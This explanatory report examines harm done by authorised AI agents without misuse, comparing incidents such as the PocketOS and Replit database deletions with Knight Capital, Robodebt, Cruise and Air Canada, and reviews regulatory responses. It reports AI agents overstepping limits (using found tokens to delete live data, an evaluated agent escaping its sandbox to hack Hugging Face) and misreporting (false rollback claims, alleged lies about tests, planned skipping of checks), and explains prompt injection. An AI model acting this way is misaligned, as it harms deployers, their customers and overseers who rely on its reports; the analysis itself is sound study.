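# Harm done by authorised AI agents without misuse, and how regulators have responded

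## What an authorised agent is, and when its harm is not misuse

An AI agent is a system in which an AI model pursues a goal over many steps by using tools such as a command line, a web browser or another program. People and companies use agents to write code, answer mail, book appointments and buy things. An agent is authorised when someone with the right to deploy it does so on purpose. In 2025 and 2026, authorised agents deleted company databases, pushed a stranger off a gym's waiting list and entered the systems of organisations unconnected to their tasks. Nobody had broken into these agents or given them malicious instructions, and their owners had not wanted the damage.

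Incident procedures written for attacks are poorly suited to harm that an authorised agent causes without misuse. After an OpenAI system affected Services Australia, the agency that pays welfare benefits, the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet examined the government's response. Its *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* found that the incident procedures were well tested for malicious activity but unsuited to recognising this kind of event.

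### How an agent works

The model at the centre of an agent only produces text. The software around it, which engineers call scaffolding, does everything else. The US standards agency NIST, in its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), defines an agent system as at least one generative model plus scaffolding that equips the model with tools.

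For example, a woman might ask an agent to look through her work inbox and suggest which messages she could archive or delete. The scaffolding passes her request to the model with a list of available tools: search the mailbox, open a message, archive it, delete it. The model produces a line of text that calls the search tool. The scaffolding runs the search using a credential (a password, key or token that gives access to an account) she supplied when she connected her mailbox. The mail server returns a list of messages, the scaffolding adds it to the model's text, and the model produces its next call. The loop ends when the model writes a final answer instead of another call. No person has to act between steps unless the scaffolding is built to stop and ask.

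*Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a scenario in which a woman named Emily asks her agent for suggestions. The agent provides them, but it also archives several threads and deletes a handful of emails, which she had not asked it to do. The deleted emails turn out to be promotions, and she loses nothing she needed. The mail server could not distinguish these deletions from ones she had requested, because each arrived with her valid credential.

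Even this small task involves several parties. The provider is the company that develops and supplies the AI model or system. The deployer is the person or organisation that puts the agent into use, and the user is whoever gives it the task. Emily is the user, and either she or her employer is the deployer, depending on who set the agent up. An infrastructure supplier, here the company that hosts the mail, runs the machines on which the agent's actions take effect. A third party is someone affected who neither supplied nor deployed the agent, such as a customer whose complaint is lost when the agent archives a thread.

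### Three meanings of "authorised"

"Authorised" can refer to who deployed an agent, what it was told to do, or what its permissions let it do. An agent is often authorised in one of these senses but not another.

Deployment is usually the easiest to establish. Emily, for example, may connect an agent to her own mailbox but not to her manager's, because a delegation can cover only the rights the user already has (*Delegation Rights*, 2026). The paper also argues that a user should be able to authorise one task without authorising the next.

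The instruction is harder to pin down, because people give it in ordinary language and leave most of it out. "Handle my travel", an example in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), sets no spending limit and leaves open whether the agent may buy a non-refundable ticket. Users also tend not to list what is off-limits, as *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) points out, so the agent has to infer the limits from context. One remedy is to write the limits down in a form that software can check, which *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) calls an authorization envelope. It specifies the permitted operations, the objects and recipients they may affect, the time window, and how far the agent may delegate the task to other agents. An envelope can stop a purchase that exceeds the budget, but it cannot establish that a purchase within budget is the one the user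 had in mind. *Protecting the System, Stranding the User* (2026) argues that software can only estimate this, because there is no record of a person's intention to check the action against.

Permission is what the agent is technically able to do with the accounts, keys and tools it holds, whether or not anyone meant it to. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a case from public incident records in which a journalist asked OpenAI's Operator agent to find cheap eggs in his neighbourhood. The agent bought a dozen for about $31 and charged them to his card. The journalist had deployed the agent and it had access to his card, but he had asked only for information.

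An invented case shows how a third party can be harmed when the three do not coincide. An office manager asks an agent to move Thursday's staff meeting to a room with more seats. The manager's account can edit every booking in the building, because a colleague widened its access years ago to resolve a clash and never narrowed it. Another team has booked the only large room. The agent deletes that team's booking, enters the staff meeting and reports success. The deployment was proper and the booking system accepted the deletion, but the manager never asked the agent to remove anyone and had no right to ask for it. The agent overstepped because, in pursuing its task, it took an action it was not asked to take. Taking an action it was told not to take would also be overstepping.

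The usual protection is least privilege, the rule that a person or program gets only the permissions its task needs. The cyber security agencies of Australia, the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand put it first among their concerns in the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026). Their examples of excessive permissions include a calendar bot that can read everybody's meetings and an email assistant that can write to any inbox. If the office manager's account had covered only the manager's own bookings, the system would have refused the deletion. The rule does less for Emily, because an agent that deletes messages after she agrees needs permission to delete, and no access setting can then block only the wrong deletions.

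The remaining option is to ask the user each time. Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, did this by default before it ran commands or changed files, but according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, users accepted 93% of the prompts and stopped paying close attention. Clicking "accept" in this way is weak evidence of consent. Anthropic's alternative is a classifier, a second model that reads the user's messages and the proposed action and blocks what looks dangerous. It let through 17% of 52 real cases in which agents went too far. The sample is small, but in most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognised the danger and misjudged whether the user had agreed to it. In August 2026 Anthropic made the classifier the default for most of its subscribers, according to its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, so software now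 makes the first judgement about what those users have authorised.

### Where misuse begins

A person misuses an AI system by using it with intent to harm or by tricking it into causing harm. A fraudster who runs an agent to deceive pensioners misuses it. So does someone who hides text in a web page telling any visiting agent to forward its user's files. This technique, called prompt injection, hides instructions in material an agent reads so that it acts against its user's wishes. Break-ins are also misuse. In a scenario from the five countries' guidance, an attacker compromises a minor tool connected to a purchasing agent and uses that access to approve payments, while the logs show only the trusted agent's activity.

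In each of these cases, someone intends the harm. NIST similarly separates attacks on a model and deliberately planted backdoors from the risk that an uncompromised model may still do harm. In August 2026, the programmer Simon Willison divided the dangers of coding agents into accidental damage and prompt injection, and worried more about prompt injection. However, when Zhang and colleagues gave agents tasks in which a forbidden action was always technically possible, the agents took it more often under ordinary work pressures (23.5% of runs) than under malicious injections (17.6%). This does not refute Willison, because the test counted how often agents overstepped, and an attacker can choose the most harmful action available to an agent.

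Whether harm counts as misuse depends on what people did to the agent or with it, even if the agent itself broke into a system. In August 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) commented on press reports that an assistant had booked gym classes earlier than the rules allowed and removed another customer from a waiting list. The directorate attributed this to an agent achieving its task in a way the user had not explicitly approved. OECD's *Claude AI Agent Hacks Melbourne Gym Booking System, Cancels User's Reservation* (2026), a machine-written entry in an incident monitor, calls the same event misuse. On the reported facts it was not, because the user wanted a place in a class and had not asked the agent to exploit anything.

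### Agent-side and operator-side failures

*Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) classifies agent failures that involve no malice by their source. It uses "operator" for the deployer, who builds and deploys the agent and holds the account with the model's provider. It defines harm as unintentional when the operator did not seek it, regardless of how severe the harm was or whether the operator is legally liable for it.

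Agent-side failures arise from how the agent pursues its goal. For example, a customer-retention agent is instructed to reduce cancellations. Messages that make customers feel guilty lower the cancellation rate, so the agent sends more of them, and more aggressive ones, until it is harassing people.

Operator-side failures come from how the operator specified or configured the agent. A misconfigured price-monitoring agent, for example, sends millions of queries an hour to another company's service and slows it down for everyone else. It checks prices as instructed, but far too often, so it does not overstep in any meaningful sense. An agent can therefore cause harm without overstepping, whereas Emily's agent overstepped but did no material harm. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) adopts the OECD's definition of an AI incident, which requires injury, disrupted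 infrastructure, violated rights, or damage to property, communities or the environment, so her lost promotions would not count.

The retention agent is also a case of reward hacking, which is reaching a high score or finishing a task in a way the designers did not intend. The five countries' guidance uses the term specification gaming for nearly the same thing. It gives the example of an agent that must keep a server running and switches off security updates because they require restarts. Ezell and colleagues mention an OpenAI agent that planned, in its written reasoning during a test, to cheat by skipping the checks on its code.

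Anthropic separates agent-side failures into different kinds, including overeager behaviour, such as using a credential the agent happened to find, and honest mistakes, such as treating a shared resource as a test copy. Better information about the system might have prevented the mistake, but not the use of the credential, because there the agent had its facts right and still did more than the user would have approved. Anthropic also lists the possibility of a model pursuing a goal of its own, but wrote that it did not see this in practice.

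Chocron and colleagues have a third group, environment-side failures, in which they classify prompt injection as unintentional harm because the operator is innocent. They do so because they want to trace agents to their owners, and for tracing it matters whether the owner is trying to hide. If the question is whether any person meant the harm, the attacker's intent counts too, and prompt injection is misuse.

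An agent's errors are harder to separate from its operator's than the examples suggest. Chocron and colleagues class an overbroad mandate such as "resolve all complaints" as an operator's error, but they attribute the consequences of the instruction to reduce cancellations, which is hardly more precise, to the agent. Ezell and colleagues avoid this difficulty by treating an incident as a chain. Choices in training and design predispose an agent to fail, the task and available tools create the opportunity, and the agent then misreads the situation or chooses the wrong action. The deleted room booking would involve all three stages: a model prone to finishing tasks even when that harms others, an account with far too much access, and a bad choice by the agent. The taxonomy is most useful for finding what might be repaired and is a poor guide to who is to blame.

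### Hard cases

Harm from reckless deployment still counts as unintentional. An operator who gives an agent broad access to live systems and leaves it unsupervised is careless, perhaps grossly so, but does not want anything to break. The classification is less certain once the operator knows about the harm. If the owner of the price monitor learns that it is crippling another company's service and leaves it running, the harm is no longer an accident, even if it was never the owner's aim.

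To test whether a model can attack computer systems, developers may switch off the safeguards that would otherwise make it refuse. The instruction to attack is real and, seen alone, would look like misuse, but the tester means the attack to stay in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment meant to keep a program's actions from reaching anything outside. In 2026 an OpenAI agent under evaluation escaped its sandbox and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Chocron and colleagues count this as unintentional harm. That seems right, since OpenAI did not want to enter Hugging Face's systems, though a developer that removes safeguards has more reason than most to expect harm.

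Sometimes nobody can apply the test of intent because nobody knows whose agent it is. Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion but did not learn from the traffic where it came from. OpenAI had separately noticed odd activity in its evaluation, and the connection became clear only when the two investigations were brought together. The provider's logs tie each model call to an account but do not show what the agent did outside, while the victim can see the agent's actions but not the account behind them. Chocron and colleagues propose that an authorised body, such as a police force or a platform's abuse team, place a distinctive reference code in something the agent will read, note the time, and ask the provider to search its logs for that code within a narrow window. This works only if a provider keeps logs. If the agent's owner runs the model on private hardware, there are no provider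 logs to search, and the victims may never find out whether the agent was a criminal's or somebody's badly configured assistant.

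## Earlier automated systems that failed, and the rules that followed

Automated systems harmed people well before anyone deployed an AI agent. Four of the best-documented cases are a stock-trading router at Knight Capital, the Robodebt scheme in Australia, a driverless Cruise car in San Francisco and a chatbot on Air Canada's website. In each case, it was clear who owned the system, the owner had deployed it on purpose, and no attacker was involved. The authorities found fault in all four cases under existing law. New rules came later, and some have yet to be made.

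### Knight Capital

Knight Capital was an American broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. Its automated router split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the exchanges without human approval. On the morning of 1 August 2012, the router sent millions of orders that no customer had asked for. In about 45 minutes, Knight acquired roughly $3.5 billion of shares and sold another $3.15 billion of shares it did not own. It lost more than $460 million on these positions, according to the US Securities and Exchange Commission's order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013).

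The fault lay in code that Knight had not used for nine years. Until 2003 the router had a function called Power Peg, which sent child orders until a counter showed that the parent order was complete. Knight stopped using Power Peg but left it on its servers. In 2005 it moved the counter to another part of the program without retesting Power Peg, which no longer stopped when an order was complete. In July 2012 Knight installed new code that reused the switch that had once activated Power Peg. This was safe only if the old code was gone, but a technician did not install the new code on one of the eight servers, and nobody checked the work. When the market opened, the switch activated Power Peg on that server, which sent child orders continuously for 212 customer orders.

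Before the market opened, an internal system sent Knight's staff 97 emails containing the error "Power Peg disabled", but Knight had not designed these as alerts and staff generally did not read them. After the opening, senior staff saw a large position building up in an account with a $2 million limit, but the limit was not connected to the router and so did not stop the orders. Engineers tried to repair the system while it was still trading by removing the new code from the seven servers that had been working properly, which activated Power Peg on those servers as well.

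Knight bore the $460 million loss, but its trades also moved prices for other traders. In 37 stocks, Knight accounted for more than half of the trading while the price moved by over 10%. Some traders got worse prices than they otherwise would have, and some got better ones.

The SEC already had a rule for this kind of failure, the market access rule, which it had adopted almost two years earlier, in November 2010. The rule, *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* (2011), requires a broker's controls to reject any order that would take the broker or a customer over a preset credit or capital threshold, as well as orders of an abnormal price or size and apparent duplicates. The broker must review the controls every year, and its chief executive must certify them. Knight's main risk monitor, by contrast, displayed positions after the trades had happened and relied on a person who knew the limits to notice a breach.

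Knight agreed to pay $12 million, less than 3% of what it had lost, and to hire an independent consultant. It neither admitted nor denied the findings. The SEC (2013) said the case was the first time it had enforced the rule. In its order, the SEC also criticised how Knight had handled an earlier accident. In October 2011, one of Knight's trading desks had used leftover test data to quote prices and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that problem without considering whether its other systems could also send erroneous orders.

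In 2014 the SEC adopted a broader rule, *Regulation Systems Compliance and Integrity*, which requires exchanges, clearing agencies and large trading venues to maintain robust systems, correct failures and notify the SEC of them. According to a legal commentary on Mondaq, Knight's failure was among the incidents behind the proposal, but the SEC declined to extend the regulation to brokers generally.

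The most useful lesson from this case for anyone deploying an agent is the value of hard limits, which work even when nobody yet knows what has gone wrong. A company can cap what an agent may spend, or how many records it may delete in an hour, using software that the agent cannot change. Numerical caps suit a broker, whose exposure is a single number, but they only catch an agent's harm when it comes in bulk. The agent that bought eggs without being asked would have stayed within any sensible spending limit. Knight's fault was also repeatable, so a test of Power Peg in 2005 could have revealed it. An agent's behaviour can vary between runs of the same task, so passing a test is weaker evidence.

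### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme lasted more than four years, compared with 45 minutes for Knight's failure. The government set it up in 2015 to recover welfare benefits it believed it had overpaid. A computer compared the income people had reported to the welfare agency with the tax office's records, and the agency sent debt notices based on the difference.

The error was in a step called income averaging. Suppose a woman earns $2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and claims benefits for the other half, truthfully reporting that she earns nothing. The tax office has a record of $26,000 for the year. Averaging spreads this over 26 fortnights, so she appears to have earned $1,000 in each fortnight she received benefits. The law required officials to assess her income fortnight by fortnight, so she owed nothing. Officials had previously checked such discrepancies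 themselves, often by contacting employers. Under Robodebt, recipients had to disprove the debt, sometimes with payslips several years old.

The government claimed more than $1.7 billion from over 400,000 people in this way, according to Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds robodebt scheme cruel and crude*. It recovered more than $750 million of that from 381,000 people (The New Daily, 2023). The Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* gives a higher count of more than 500,000 victims. Mothers told the later inquiry about children who had died by suicide after receiving debt notices.

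Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* includes those accounts and also notes that a review tribunal rejected income averaging in numerous cases while the scheme was running. Each decision settled one person's debt but left the calculation in place for everyone else. The scheme ended only after the Federal Court found it unlawful in late 2019. In 2020 the government reduced all debts based on averaging to zero, settled a class action and apologised.

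A royal commission, Australia's most powerful form of public inquiry, reported in July 2023. It found that the scheme produced inaccurate results and broke the income rules of the Social Security Act, according to *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by APRA, Australia's financial regulator. JURIST's *Australia Robodebt royal commission hands down findings, recommends referrals for prosecution* (2023) quotes the commission calling Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". In a sealed chapter, the commission recommended that the authorities consider action against individuals. The software worked as officials designed it, and the commission heard that officials had ignored advice that the design was unlawful. In the terms used for agents, this was an operator-side failure without any overstepping.

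Several of the 57 recommendations in the *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023) concerned automated decisions in general. The commission wanted a clear way for people to have such decisions reviewed, and a body to monitor how agencies make them (iTnews, *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*). The government consulted on a legal framework from November 2024 to January 2025, and the work was still under way in May 2026.

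A narrower duty takes effect first, on 10 December 2026. It comes from a 2024 amendment to the Privacy Act and applies to businesses as well as government agencies. The privacy regulator, the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC), sets out three conditions in the OAIC's *Automated Decision-Making Transparency Obligation (APP 1) Issues Paper* (2026):

- The organisation has arranged for a computer program to make a decision, or to do something substantially and directly related to making it.
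- The decision could reasonably be expected to significantly affect a person's rights or interests.
- The program uses personal information about that person.

If all three hold, the organisation's privacy policy must state what kinds of personal information the program uses and what kinds of decisions it makes or contributes to. The regulator published its guidance at the end of September 2026 (OAIC, *New resources on transparency for use of AI and automated decision-making*, 2026). According to HopgoodGanim Lawyers' *The looming December 2026 privacy changes*, that guidance extends beyond AI to spreadsheets with automated formulas, so arithmetic as simple as Robodebt's can fall under the duty. The duty still applies when an employee approves the result, if the employee relies heavily on the program's recommendation.

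This is still much less than the royal commission asked for. As the OAIC acknowledges, the amendment does not give people a right to contest a decision or require organisations to notify those affected. A Western Australian law that began on 1 July 2026 goes further. It requires the organisations it covers to tell people about significant automated decisions, explain them on request and let people ask for a human to intervene.

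The federal duty probably would not have stopped Robodebt. An agency could have truthfully disclosed in its privacy policy that a program used tax records to calculate debts, without revealing that the program averaged income. Disclosure would at least help outsiders find such programs, which is currently difficult. In October 2025, the regulator looked at 23 agencies with legal authority to automate decisions. Only 17% disclosed in their mandatory public information that they did so, and for 74%, the regulator could not tell from public sources whether they used automation at all. The OAIC's *Automated decision making and public reporting under the Freedom of Information Act* cites Robodebt as a reason for more openness, although the regulator traces the new duty to a separate review of the Privacy Act.

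Robodebt is the strongest argument for having a person check an automated decision before it takes effect. This is harder with agents because they make so many decisions. A welfare officer can examine one debt and ask for the payslips, but an agent may take hundreds of small actions in an afternoon, and people asked to approve each one may stop paying close attention, as Claude Code's users did. Robodebt also applied one formula to everyone, so a single ruling against the formula could end it. An agent's errors may not share a formula that a court could strike down. The disclosure duty covers decisions about people, so it would generally not apply to an agent that deletes its own company's files. Australia is planning a separate law on AI.

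### Cruise and Waymo

Of the four systems, the Cruise car was the most like an agent, because it had to interpret its surroundings and choose what to do next. On the night of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman who was crossing the road and threw her into the car's path. The car braked, hit her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the collision as a side impact, and the car started to pull over, as it would after a minor crash. The woman was trapped underneath, and the car dragged her about 20 feet, seriously injuring her. Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, had received permission less than two months earlier to charge for driverless rides throughout the city at any hour.

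In Anthropic's terms, this was closer to an honest mistake than to overeager behaviour. Pulling out of traffic is sensible after most collisions, but the software had registered this one incorrectly. Cruise recalled 950 cars the following month to change how they responded after a crash.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, saying that the cars were unsafe and that the company had misrepresented safety information. The department said Cruise had shown officials video only up to the first stop, and that they learned of the dragging from another agency. Cruise replied that it had shown the whole video. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm Cruise hired to investigate, concluded in January 2024 that staff had tried to play the full recording at meetings with regulators, but that poor internet connections may have kept officials from seeing the end.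 The staff did not mention the dragging aloud.

Cruise's early written report to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal road safety regulator, also left out the dragging. A 2021 agency order required companies to report serious crashes involving automated cars within a day of learning of them. The agency imposed a $1.5 million penalty in September 2024. California's Public Utilities Commission had already settled for $112,500. In November 2024 Cruise admitted to the US Department of Justice that it had filed a false report to influence a federal investigation and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine. All three penalties were for what Cruise told regulators or withheld from them, not for the dragging itself. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business a month later.

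California's more recent action against Waymo, Google's sister company, was narrower. On 11 November 2026 the state barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after several entered a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars holding back traffic. Waymo said there were no collisions or injuries, and it paused driverless freeway rides nationwide. Fortune reported in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (2026) that a week later the cars were still giving more than half a million rides a week on city streets. According to the company's analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles, cited in the same article, its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers.

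A car with a good average record may still be unable to handle a police roadblock. California could act on that specific weakness by closing one type of road to Waymo, without waiting for someone to get hurt or stopping a service that may well be safer than human drivers overall. This is similar to least privilege, with the regulator deciding the permissions.

Both responses depended on arrangements that most agents lack. A driverless car needs a permit, which the state can suspend within a day, and it carries cameras that record what happened. A company generally needs no permit to give an agent access to its email or its customers' bookings. A one-day reporting deadline that starts when the operator learns of the harm also has little effect if the operator never learns of it. Cruise had the video within hours, whereas OpenAI and Hugging Face each held only part of the evidence about the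 2026 intrusion.

### Moffatt v. Air Canada

Jake Moffatt took Air Canada to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims, over information from the airline's chatbot. After his grandmother died in November 2022, the chatbot told him that he could book a flight immediately and apply for the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days. It linked to a page on the same website where the airline stated that it did not give the discount after travel. Moffatt bought two tickets for C$1,630.36 in total and applied within the 90 days, but did not get the discount. An Air Canada employee later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

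In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), Christopher Rivers, a member of the Civil Resolution Tribunal, treated this as negligent misrepresentation, an established ground for claiming damages. He found that Air Canada owed Moffatt a duty of care because Moffatt was its customer, and that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make its information accurate. The information was wrong, and Moffatt had reasonably relied on it, since customers have no reason to check one part of a company's website against another. Moffatt lost money because he would not have flown at short notice at the full fare. The tribunal awarded him C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees.

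Air Canada had argued, without explaining why, that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Rivers said this in effect treated the chatbot as a separate legal entity, and called it "a remarkable submission". Press accounts often attribute the separate-entity claim to the airline itself. Rivers found that the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site.

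The ruling is famous for its clarity but has little weight as precedent. Decisions of a small claims tribunal do not bind the courts. The tribunal held no oral hearing, Moffatt represented himself, and an employee represented the airline. Air Canada wanted to rely on the terms of its tariff but never produced them, so the tribunal did not have to decide whether a contract term could have excluded liability. The airline also gave no information about the kind of chatbot it was using. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, a post to a mailing list for legal scholars, Hedley (2024) called the ruling a low-level decision with only a superficial analysis of the problem, although he expected many similar cases. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, the lawyer Barry Sookman (2024) called it a milestone, but also an incremental step from earlier cases about pre-programmed tools.

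The principle that operators are responsible for their automated systems does not depend on this one decision, and a higher court would be unlikely to let a company deny responsibility for its own website. It is less clear how far the reasoning extends beyond a company's own customers. Moffatt had a commercial relationship with Air Canada, read a false statement and acted on it. The gym customer whom somebody else's assistant removed from a waiting list had no relationship with the assistant's user and had not relied on anything the assistant said, so that customer could not bring Moffatt's claim and would need another legal basis for holding anyone liable.

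## Coding agents that deleted live data

A coding agent writes and runs software, using the same commands a developer would use to create or delete a database. Developers usually keep a live copy of a system for customers and at least one test copy, where mistakes should do no harm. In 2025 and 2026, several agents deleted live data. The companies that had deployed the agents and those companies' customers suffered most of the damage.

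### PocketOS

PocketOS sells software that car rental firms use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. On the afternoon of Friday 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted its live database in about nine seconds. The agent was Cursor, a programming tool, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. The company's founder, Jer Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, described the sequence the next day:

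1. The agent was doing a routine task in the test environment when it ran into a credential mismatch.
2. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume, a unit of storage at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's systems. Nobody had asked it to delete anything.
3. It needed a credential to do this, so it looked for one and found a token in a file that had nothing to do with the task. Crane's company had created the token to add and remove web domains.
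4. It sent one deletion request to Railway's API, the interface through which programs give Railway commands. The token worked for everything in the account, and Railway carried out the request without asking for confirmation.
5. The volume held the live database. It also held the database's backups, which disappeared with it.

Railway's account, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, confirms that the agent found a token on the user's machine and used it to delete a live volume. The evidence for the earlier steps is weaker because it comes from Crane, who relied partly on what the agent told him. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database”* therefore advised readers to treat the details with caution.

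On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect cars from rental firms that had no record of their bookings. Crane restored a three-month-old backup and spent the day helping his customers rebuild the missing reservations from payment records, calendars and emails.

Reports differ on the date of the deletion, how long the outage lasted and what PocketOS recovered. *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company* (Leib, ABC News, 2026) implies that the deletion happened on the Saturday. Crane's post puts it on Friday afternoon and refers to 23 April as the day before, and the AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page also gives 24 April.

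OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), a machine-written summary, gives a figure of 30 hours for the outage, but this seems to be a misreading. When Crane wrote his post, he had been waiting 30 hours for Railway to tell him whether it could recover the data. By then his customers were working again from the old backup, so the complete outage was shorter than 30 hours, though Crane did not give its exact length. The most recent three months of data were missing for about two days.

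Railway recovered the data on Sunday 26 April. Crane told ABC News that Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, had restored it within 30 minutes of learning of the problem. According to Abdelwahab, PocketOS got all of it back. Railway keeps separate "disaster backups" at another site, and the agent's request had only made the ordinary backups look unavailable.

Other customers may not get the same help. A user called nouvic, who lost a live database at Railway around 27 April, asked in *Production PostgreSQL data loss, need recovery assistance* whether the company held any snapshots of its infrastructure, and was told that it did not offer them. This is hard to reconcile with Abdelwahab's statement that Railway keeps disaster backups for everyone, unless it reserves them for its own emergencies and made an exception for a customer whose post had millions of views.

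### Replit

Nine months earlier, in July 2025, an agent made by the software company Replit had deleted a live database belonging to Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for people who run software businesses. Lemkin was building an app by describing what he wanted to the agent, a practice known as vibe coding. After nine days, according to SaaStr, the agent deleted records on 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies.

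Lemkin had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change the software, and had warned the agent eleven times in capital letters. But Replit had no setting to enforce a freeze, so this one existed only as words in the conversation. Replit also used the same database for development and live data, which Lemkin had not realised. When the agent's queries returned empty results, it ran destructive commands, and nothing prevented them from reaching the live records.

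The agent then told Lemkin that he could not roll the database back to an earlier state because it had destroyed every version, but he tried the rollback himself and recovered the data, Fortune (2025) reported. SaaStr called the agent's statement deception, but also noted that the agent had no access to Replit's documentation on rollbacks, so the false statement may have been a mistake. Missing documentation is less likely to explain some of the other behaviour Lemkin complained about. According to NDTV, he accused the agent of hiding bugs behind invented data and lying about test results.

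Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable, offered Lemkin a refund and announced several changes within days:

- Replit began to create separate development and live databases automatically, with the agent confined to the development one by default.
- It improved its tools for restoring earlier versions and gave the agent access to the documentation about them.
- It started work on a planning mode, in which the agent can discuss changes but cannot make them.

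Replit has since added a check that runs when a developer publishes an update. It flags database changes that could remove data and lets the developer try the app on a copy of the live database first.

SaaStr doubted that a planning mode would enforce a freeze. Separate databases are a better protection because they can keep live data safe even when the agent ignores its instructions. Masad overstated this protection when he said the separation would prevent such accidents "categorically". PocketOS already had separate test and live environments, but its agent used a credential it found to cross from one to the other.

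### DataTalks.Club and *The Challenge Sverige*

Alexey Grigorev runs DataTalks.Club, a site that teaches data engineering. Late on 26 February 2026, his agent, Claude Code, deleted the site's course platform and two and a half years of students' homework and projects. News of the deletion spread in March, after Grigorev published a post-mortem, *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*, under the name alexeyondata.

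Grigorev used Terraform, a program that builds and removes cloud infrastructure and records what it manages in a state file. He wanted to add a second website to the same setup. Claude advised him to keep the two sites separate, but he overruled it to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month. He had just changed computers and left the state file on the old one, so Terraform had no record of the existing infrastructure and began building duplicates. Grigorev stopped it and asked Claude to delete only the duplicates.

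While Claude was doing that, Grigorev copied the old state file from the other computer. Claude unpacked it, so Terraform's list now included the live course platform. Claude then said it would use Terraform's "destroy" command because this would be cleaner than deleting items one by one. Grigorev thought this sounded logical and let it run. The command deleted the live database and all the snapshots he could see. Amazon's support staff found a snapshot he could not see and restored it about 24 hours after the deletion.

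In this case, Grigorev had asked for a deletion, and Claude deleted the wrong things. He blamed himself for relying too much on the agent. That is mostly fair, since he had rejected good advice and then watched Claude announce the command that did the damage. But Claude also had the information it needed to notice that the list had changed, and did not check it.

The evidence about the Swedish reality show *The Challenge Sverige* is much thinner. In October 2026 the newspaper Aftonbladet reported that the production company, Mastiff, had given an AI agent access to its servers and that the agent had wiped the edited season. *Did AI Really Delete This Reality Show's Entire Season* (Prada, 2026) reports that the broadcaster, TV4, blamed human error and a failed backup. The premiere, planned for 22 November, moved to 2027 so that editors could re-edit every episode. Estimates of the lost work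 range from weeks in Prada's article to "hundreds of days" in TechRadar's *Rogue AI agent reportedly deletes full season of Swedish TV show*.

Both explanations could be true, because giving an unsupervised agent write access to the only copy of a season would be a human error, as would failing to check the backup. But TV4's statement is also consistent with an accident in which the agent played little part, so the case is weak evidence about agents.

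Similar reports have continued. TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* describes a developer who said Claude Code had deleted 48,000 files in 103 seconds. These cases are known because people chose to publicise them, so they are a poor guide to how often agents delete data.

### The dispute over Amazon's Kiro

Amazon's cloud business, AWS, had a smaller accident in mid-December 2025 that became known for the dispute over its cause. The Financial Times reported it in February, citing four people familiar with the matter (Rosner-Uddin, 2026, *An AI coding bot took down Amazon Web Services*). Engineers had allowed Kiro, Amazon's own coding agent, to make changes to a system. Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment", and the resulting interruption lasted 13 hours. It affected Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their cloud spending, in one region in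 mainland China.

Amazon published a rebuttal that blamed the interruption on user error, specifically a misconfigured role (a set of permissions that a person or program can take on). It argued that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool, or with a person typing the commands. A spokesperson told The Stack that Kiro asks for authorisation by default, and that the engineer's role had "broader permissions than expected".

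The two accounts overlap. Amazon did not deny in its rebuttal that Kiro had made the change, and the newspaper's sources described a problem with access: Kiro had the same permissions as the engineer using it, and nobody had required the second person's approval that such a change would normally need. The two sides disagree about which of these facts to call the cause. Amazon has a commercial interest in the answer because it sells Kiro. Some of the employees who spoke to the newspaper were sceptical of the company's push to use AI tools, which may also have influenced their view.

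Rosner-Uddin also reported that another Amazon AI tool had been involved in a second, earlier outage. Amazon called the claim that this outage had affected AWS "entirely false". A spokesperson then told GeekWire that it had happened elsewhere in Amazon, which left open whether an AI tool had contributed.

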